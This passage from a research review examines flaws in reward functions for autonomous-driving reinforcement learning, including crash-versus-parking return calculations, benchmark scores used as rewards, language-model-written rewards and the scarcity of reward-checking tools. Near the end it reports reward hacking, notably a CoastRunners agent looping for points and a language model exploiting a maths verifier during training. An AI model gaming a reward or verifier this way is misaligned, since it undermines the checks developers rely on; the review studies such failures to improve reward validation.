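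For the parked-car comparison, take a 30-second drive at 10 metres per second with every weight at its maximum, as in the team's own tests. Driving well earns 0.05 points per second from waypoints and about 0.005 from the small terms for lane position, direction and movement. Parking in the lane still earns about 0.003 per second. A collision at this speed costs 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 points. The returns are then

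- full drive: 30 × 0.055 ≈ 1.66
- crash after 15 seconds: 15 × 0.055 − 2 ≈ −1.17
- parked: 30 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.08.

This reward ranks the crash below parking on short drives. After about 40 seconds of good driving, the car has earned enough reward to offset the collision penalty. Even on the 30-second drive, driving scores the same on average as parking when 44% of drives succeed, which is roughly one collision every 390 metres.

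### Training on the benchmark score

Many recent planners learn from the score that will later judge them. NAVSIM is a popular benchmark that scores short planned drives in recorded scenes. *NoRD* (2026), which presents a driving model that takes in images and text, gives the formula for its first score, PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12.

The terms mean the same as in EPDMS, NAVSIM's later score, and C is a single measure of comfort. *AffordDrive3D* (2026) uses PDMS directly as its reward. *LaST-VLA* (2026) combines PDMS with rewards for output format and for reaching the goal. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses the components of EPDMS instead.

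A car that starts at rest and stays there scores 1 on everything except progress. Its PDMS is 7/12, or 0.58, and its EPDMS is 11/16, or 0.69. A crash scores 0 under either, so both correctly rank parking above crashing. But a perfect drive scores only 1, not much more than parking. The last column of the table shows how likely a crash has to be before parking scores as well as driving.

| Reward | Crash | Parked | Full drive | Crash chance at which they tie |
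|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 | 0 | 100 | None: a certain crash beats parking |
| Sisask and colleagues | −1.17 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 56% |
| PDMS | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 42% |
| EPDMS | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 31% |

For the two NAVSIM scores, these are chances of crashing within a few seconds. The scores were designed to compare planners on ordinary scenes, where a decent planner rarely crashes, so a tolerance of 42% does little harm. When a score is used as a reward, it also has to guide an agent through scenes where a crash is likely.

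The progress term is still necessary. In an experiment with EPDMS components, a planner trained on the safety terms alone scored 72.0, while one trained with progress and comfort as well scored 85.3. Some loss is expected from the formula, since a parked car gets the maximum safety score.

Training on the score raises the score. *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports a gain of 2.8 points, to 89.6 out of 100. A higher score is weak evidence of better driving where the score is wrong, and EPDMS differed from human judgement on more than half of the hard pairs that Song and colleagues collected. The result also depends on the learning method. *NoRD* trained the same model on the same score with two versions of one algorithm, which reached 77.2 and 85.6.

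A score used as a reward keeps its technical problems. *AffordDrive3D* points out that one comfort term in EPDMS can't be calculated for a single trajectory because it compares two consecutive moments. *DriveFine* (2026) marks some of its results as coming from a bug-fixed version of NAVSIM. A bug in a benchmark distorts rankings, and it can also affect what an agent learns if the benchmark's score is the reward. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict PDMS and uses the predictions as a reward, which adds the model's errors to those of the score.

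Other benchmarks have gaps that anyone can find by reading the rules. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress, so running a light can be an advantage. When Jaeger and colleagues trained on nuPlan, they also dropped the red-light penalty, partly because labeling errors often make the recorded human drivers appear to run lights. A list of required attributes would quickly catch this omission, but the researchers already knew about it and accepted it for practical reasons.

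They also tried a version of their reward that sums progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same 5:5:4:2 ratio as nuPlan's score. This version scored about 2.5 points higher, but they don't recommend it in general. A parked car can collect 11/16 of that sum, and early tests in CARLA went worse because agents got stuck not driving. In nuPlan, cars start at the recorded human driver's speed, so an agent can't just stay parked.

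### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward as a short program, and a search can then improve it. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, applied this to driving with GPT-4. The process runs in a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of reward functions from a description of the task.
2. The system trains an agent on each one until it stops improving.
3. People watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, choose the better driving, and tick boxes for what was good or bad.
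4. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns these choices into a score for each reward.
5. GPT-4 changes one part of a good reward or combines parts of two, using the ticked comments, and the new rewards go back to step 2.

The system keeps a new reward that scores at least its group's average. It maintains several groups and occasionally moves rewards between them so that the search doesn't converge too early on one idea.

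People therefore judge the system only after training, and they never rank drives to test a reward's formula. The advantage is that they judge the behaviour the reward produces, but they need a full training run to discover a mistake that is visible in the code.

The paper prints an example of two rewards being combined. The resulting program gives points for speed, up to 1 point for having 20 metres clear ahead, and −100 for a collision, then limits the total to between −1 and 1. The limit shrinks the collision penalty from 100 to 1, which is the clipping problem that Knox warns about. It also means that a car parked on a clear road gets the maximum of 1 at every step, the same as a car driving perfectly. The printed code is a shortened illustration, so the missing lines may change this, and nothing suggests that the search selected this reward. Still, a checking program could flag both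 problems in less than a second by running the code on a handful of made-up states.

Later systems mostly change where the feedback comes from. In *LearningFlow* (2025), which is for city driving, one language-model agent analyses the task before another writes the reward. The system then revises the reward using success rates and the values of the reward's separate terms. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) does something similar for groups of vehicles driving together, and uses training curves as feedback. *R^2E* (2026), which isn't specific to driving, describes the human feedback in *REvolve* as costly. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for mobile robots in three stages, each with different feedback.

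The analysis step in *LearningFlow* comes before training, but it helps write the reward rather than test it. The filter in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tests rewards before training, but it probably contributed little.

### Do simpler rewards need less checking?

Jaeger and colleagues make a good case that simpler rewards cause fewer problems. Their reward gives agents no points for standing at a red light, so the trick that Roach's agents learned gains them no reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* offers some support from self-play. It compared a reward covering goals, collisions and leaving the road with one that also covered comfort and lane position. Agents trained with either reward did worse among unfamiliar drivers than among copies of themselves, and the gap was wider with the longer reward.

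But simple rewards have failed in equally basic ways. Jaeger and colleagues describe earlier work by Lu and others that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. The reward worked for Lu and others because their agent also learned to imitate human drivers. The reward in *CaRL* is also simple, but it ranks a crash above parking, and the value it gives ten seconds depends on a training setting.

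Such faults are easier to find in a simple reward. The sums for *CaRL* take a few lines because its reward has one source of points and a fixed total. Checking the Tartu reward required assumptions about speed, lane position and waypoint spacing, and checking Roach's would also require the output of a rule-based planner at every step. This is a good reason to prefer a simple reward, but simple rewards still need to be checked.

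### What the papers can't tell us

Nearly all the systems here drive only in simulation or on recorded scenes, so mistakes in their rewards matter less than they would for a company with cars on public roads. Such a company may test its rewards thoroughly and publish nothing, or it may rely on other safeguards and hardly test its rewards. Researchers may also do quick calculations and leave them out of the paper. The published record supports the narrower claim that simple checks still find serious faults in rewards from 2025 and 2026.

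## Why are automatic validation tools scarce in driving?

Driving has a few programs that check part of a reward before training, but none that checks all of it. Researchers have described many conditions that make such a program hard to build or that draw effort to other problems. The claim that these conditions cause the shortage is mostly inference, because nobody seems to have asked the teams that write driving rewards why they don't test them automatically.

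### Is there really a gap?

For their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a comprehensive framework for validating reward functions and found only the eight sanity checks of Knox and colleagues, which people have to work through by hand. They called for an automatic framework because some of those checks are hard to do manually. For example, they argue that driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward has loopholes that encourage bad behaviour.

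Gu repeated the claim the same year, citing the review, and suggested that model checking could contribute to such a framework. Gu's queries test properties that a designer has written down, so they verify a reward rather than validate it.

MoVEMo had done the same kind of checking in 2018, but the review doesn't mention it. Mallozzi and colleagues describe it as infrastructure for verifying and enforcing reward functions, and they packaged the software so that others could run it. The review's claim of a gap is therefore wrong if any automatic check of a driving reward counts as a framework, but correct if a framework must also establish that the checked properties are the right ones, which MoVEMo leaves to the designer. Because the review uses the word "comprehensive", its claim is probably correct.

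Members of the same group used other approaches in two later papers. In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues evaluated their new reward by how trained agents drove. In 2026, Abouelazm and colleagues cited the sanity checks and their own review as evidence that handwritten rewards go wrong, then proposed a learning method that keeps the objectives separate.

Sun and colleagues, who also cite the review, come closer to what it asked for. They describe the testing of driving metrics as underexplored and provide two sets of human judgements for it. A program can compare a metric with these judgements without new human input. If the metric is also used as a reward, this amounts to automatic validation, but only on the cases in the two sets.

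Song and colleagues chose trajectory pairs that differ in progress or lane keeping and score perfectly on everything else, including collisions. A reward with no collision penalty would lose nothing on this test, and the test would miss the fault that Knox and colleagues found in seven of nine rewards.

Every pair includes the trajectory of the human who drove through the recorded scene. A measure of distance from that trajectory always picks it, and agrees with the labels on 608 of the 862 remaining pairs (70.5%). In Song's full set of 1,166 pairs, the annotator preferred the human trajectory in 912. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human trajectory in all 304 pairs that Sun and colleagues removed as ambiguous. This strengthens the suspicion that the smaller set no longer tests whether a score recognises sensible caution.

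*DriveReward* adds a benchmark of 5,000 samples for models that predict rewards. Its labels for collisions and progress come from the same rules as NAVSIM's score, and a large vision-language model labels red lights and solid lines. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model reproduces the rules and can't reveal a mistake in them. General-purpose models did poorly on it. The best one tested judged collisions correctly 64.2% of the time, while a small model trained for the task reached 80.6%.

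### Do people disagree too much about good driving?

A validation tool needs a standard to compare the reward with. Knox and colleagues list groups whose interests a driving reward should serve, including passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents. How much each group should count depends on the vehicle and the region. They had found no work on how to measure the fit between a reward and these interests, so a program would have no agreed quantity to calculate.

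Existing scores have the same weakness. In Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, experts rate three reference trajectories, and a planned drive gets a score based on the closest one. Song and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly explained how a 7 differs from an 8. They also report that trained human drivers average only 0.90 out of 1 on EPDMS in NAVSIM's test scenes, losing points mainly for lane keeping, progress and comfort. Either those people drove imperfectly or the score is wrong, and no accepted reference exists to settle which.

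The well-documented disagreement explains only why nobody can automate the hard judgments. Software testers often lack a test oracle, a way to determine the correct output. A partial remedy is *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester specifies how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, without having to specify the correct output for either. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained policies, includes this method and states its general form as a rule that if inputs x and y stand in a certain relation, then the outputs P(x) and P(y) must stand in another.

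For a driving reward, x and y could be two drives and P the program that adds up the return. Two relations would already be useful:

- If y is a version of x in which the car crashes halfway, and z is a version in which it never sets off, then G(y) should be lower than G(z).
- If y is the mirror image of x on a symmetrical, empty racetrack, then G(y) should equal G(x).

The first relation is the crash-and-parking comparison, which a program could repeat for thousands of routes. Checking the second would catch a probable misprint in the racing reward that Mallozzi and colleagues used for comparison. As printed, the formula gives a car pointing to one side a higher reward than its mirror image. A tester can check both relations without deciding what return a drive should receive.

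Satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for a reward to be good. The relations are easy to check, and almost everyone would accept them, so disagreement about good driving can't be why such tests are rare.

### What do safety standards require?

Existing standards don't supply the missing reference. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither defines safety in a form that a designer could write into a reward. They also found no standard definition of progress. The prevailing comfort standard measures vibrations that reach a passenger's spine and accounts for the passenger's age and height, which is impractical for a car that changes passengers all day and sometimes drives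 empty.

The list should also include UL 4600, on the safety case for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which appeared after the review. The review's finding doesn't cover these two documents, so it doesn't prove that no standard requires evidence about the reward.

Guidance written specifically for reinforcement learning mentions the reward but calls for little evidence about it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* is non-binding research guidance that adapts AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages, from setting safety requirements to deployment. In the fourth stage, the team designs the reward, trains the agent and records the reward in a development log. The required outputs of that stage are the log, the trained model and the model's test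 results, but not evidence that the reward ranks behaviour correctly.

The guidance also allows a team to train several models on different rewards and keep the one that does best in its own tests. This is the trial-and-error design that the sanity checks warn about. A separate team then verifies the chosen model, preferably with scenarios that could expose reward hacking. If the model fails, the developers return to an earlier stage. They would discover a fault in the reward only after training, if at all.

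The paper's own example would have benefited from an earlier check. A small wheeled vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. Its reward at each step is

R = r − c,

where r is positive when the vehicle gets closer to the goal. As printed, the cost c is −10 for hitting the obstacle and −0.1 for being in an unsafe zone. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the vehicle gains 10 points by crashing. The trained vehicle hit the obstacle in only 7.6% of 1,000 tests, so the sign is probably a misprint and the code was presumably right. The formal requirements contain a similar slip. State 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, yet the printed formulas demand state 2 with a probability of at least 60% and state 3 with a probability of at most 10%. A one-line test that a collision lowers the reward would have flagged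 the first error.

Better standards might help less than hoped. Usable mathematical definitions of safe driving already exist, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which specifies the distances a car must keep by considering the worst case. Yet Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning work that had built this definition into its reward, so the lack of a definition in a standard is probably not the main obstacle.

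### Do rewards differ too much, or do the models grow too large?

A tool is more attractive to build if many people can use it, but driving rewards are mostly custom-made. Abouelazm and colleagues list eight works on city driving, four on merging, two on lane changes and two on racing. Nobody had developed a way to switch between such rewards during a drive. A shared tool would have to provide the input signals for each reward and suitable scenes for each task.

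The variety of reward functions surely adds work, but Knox and colleagues applied one comparison to nine quite different ones and had more trouble with missing details than with the differences. If teams published their reward code and settings, a program could do much of the same work.

The problem with exhaustive checking is better documented, because formal models grow too fast to include much traffic. Gu names two other barriers to using formal methods in driving: the mathematics is difficult, and few tools can display models and counterexamples. Mallozzi and colleagues also call writing temporal properties error-prone, and their published formulas support that. Reward machines learned from data also become extremely large, which impedes formal verification, according to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026).

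The researchers themselves link this cause, at least, to the scarcity of tools, but it explains only the lack of exhaustive ones. A program that adds up the returns of a few thousand drives needs a simulator or a set of recordings, and driving researchers have plenty of both.

### Where does the effort go instead?

Gu notes that most research combining model checking with reinforcement learning is about safety, and often about shields that block an agent's dangerous actions. Tools such as *Gimitest* likewise test the trained policy. This priority makes sense because the policy controls the car and can be unsafe even if the reward is perfect. A shield also makes fixing a bad reward less urgent, because it stops some of the worst actions whatever the reward encourages. But it doesn't correct the trade-offs among the actions it permits, such as how long to wait before passing a cyclist.

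Some researchers define a good reward in a way that rules out testing it before training. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), which describes a system that generates driving rewards automatically, defines the best reward as the one whose trained policy achieves the highest fitness, measured by success rate. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its reward method with fourteen others by how well the trained agents drive. All the agents use the same network and training settings, which makes the comparison fair for those settings. But Booth and colleagues found in their toy world that a different learning rate could change the ranking of rewards almost completely.

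Sun and colleagues observe that driving evaluation has received far less attention than models and data. Incentives are a plausible explanation, since a higher driving score makes a more obvious headline than a reward with fewer faults, but this is entirely inferred. A simpler explanation, that people may never learn to test rewards, fits equally well. Knox and colleagues found that the standard reinforcement learning textbook has only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure exists, so anyone trained on that book would have to invent the checks.

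Many driving teams may also not need a reward function. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) describe imitation learning as the dominant approach in driving. In this approach, a program learns to copy recorded human drivers, so nobody has to write a reward. They attribute the limited use of reinforcement learning to a lack of standardised, efficient research software, and built a framework to provide it. The framework includes a set of reward functions, which they compare by training agents.

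Low demand probably held back reward-testing tools, but this explanation is getting weaker because many planners now learn by imitation first and then improve through reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys this second phase and describes both rule-based and learned rewards for it. Conventional planners have always needed such tools too, because they choose a path by minimising a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Knox's and Abouelazm's teams both say their criticisms also apply to cost functions.

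### Which causes are specific to driving?

In the table, "documented" means that researchers have reported the condition itself. Except where noted, its effect on the supply of tools is an inference.

| Possible cause | Status | Specific to driving? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed reference for good driving | Documented | Partly. Other physical tasks share it, but many maths problems have a known answer. |
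| No definitions in standards that a reward can use | Documented for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Probably not. Other fields test rewards without such standards. |
| A different reward for each task | Documented | No |
| Formal models too large and too hard to use | Documented, including the effect on formal tools | No |
| Attention to trained policies and shields | Documented | Probably not |
| Incentives to publish driving scores | Inferred | No |
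| Dominance of imitation learning | Documented | No. Language models also start by imitating people. |
| Risk of trying out a reward on the road | Documented | Largely, though some robots pose similar risks |

Mallozzi and colleagues note that agents have mastered Atari and board games with the score as their reward, whereas a car has no score. Even in games, the score can be a poor reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent kept hitting targets that gave points and never finished the race. But anyone can see that the boat hasn't finished, so researchers can easily tell that the reward has failed. That may be why so many reward-checking methods were first tried in games and toy worlds.

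Robotics is closer to driving. Knox and colleagues expect the difficulties of designing rewards for driving to affect other physical tasks, and they say that, anecdotally, the same flaws are common throughout reinforcement learning, though their evidence comes only from driving. Sun and colleagues describe several ways that researchers in robotics and other fields test an evaluation method. Some check whether it prefers the actions people prefer. Others use it as a reward, or to choose between policies, and see whether real-world performance improves. This second test is often too costly and impractical for cars. Researchers can discover a bad reward by letting a robot arm drop a block many times, but not by letting a car crash repeatedly on public roads.

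Examples of bad driving are scarce for the same reason. *DriveReward* found that public driving datasets consist mostly of safe, ordinary driving, so it had to add artificial bad trajectories. Language-model researchers can safely generate thousands of wrong answers. Driving researchers can do much the same in simulation, so this obstacle mainly affects tests that rely on recorded drives.

The practice of testing rewards separately is most developed in language-model training. The reward there often comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, and researchers can run it on a fixed set of answers before any training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends comparing strict and permissive versions of a verifier and inspecting the answers on which they differ. A driving team could do the same with two versions of a collision rule.

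Such tests haven't solved the problem even there. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a verifier for maths answers that did well on a fixed test set, but a language model learned to exploit it after about 450 rounds of training. The researchers noticed because they also had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 questions at regular intervals, and the verifier's reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts. Training eventually collapsed. A driving reward that did well on a benchmark of ordinary trips could fail in the same way.

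The comparison suggests that whether a reward gets automatic validation tools depends more on the kind of reward than on the field. People who train a model expect to test it on unseen data, so they usually benchmark a trained reward model too, while a handwritten formula looks finished once it runs. Driving fits this pattern, since its 2025 and 2026 benchmarks appeared together with trained judges and reward models. This is only an inference from a few papers, but if it is right, handwritten rewards will get automatic tests mainly by borrowing those built for trained ones. The pairs that Song and colleagues collected could test a formula as easily as a neural network, but crash examples would need to be added first.
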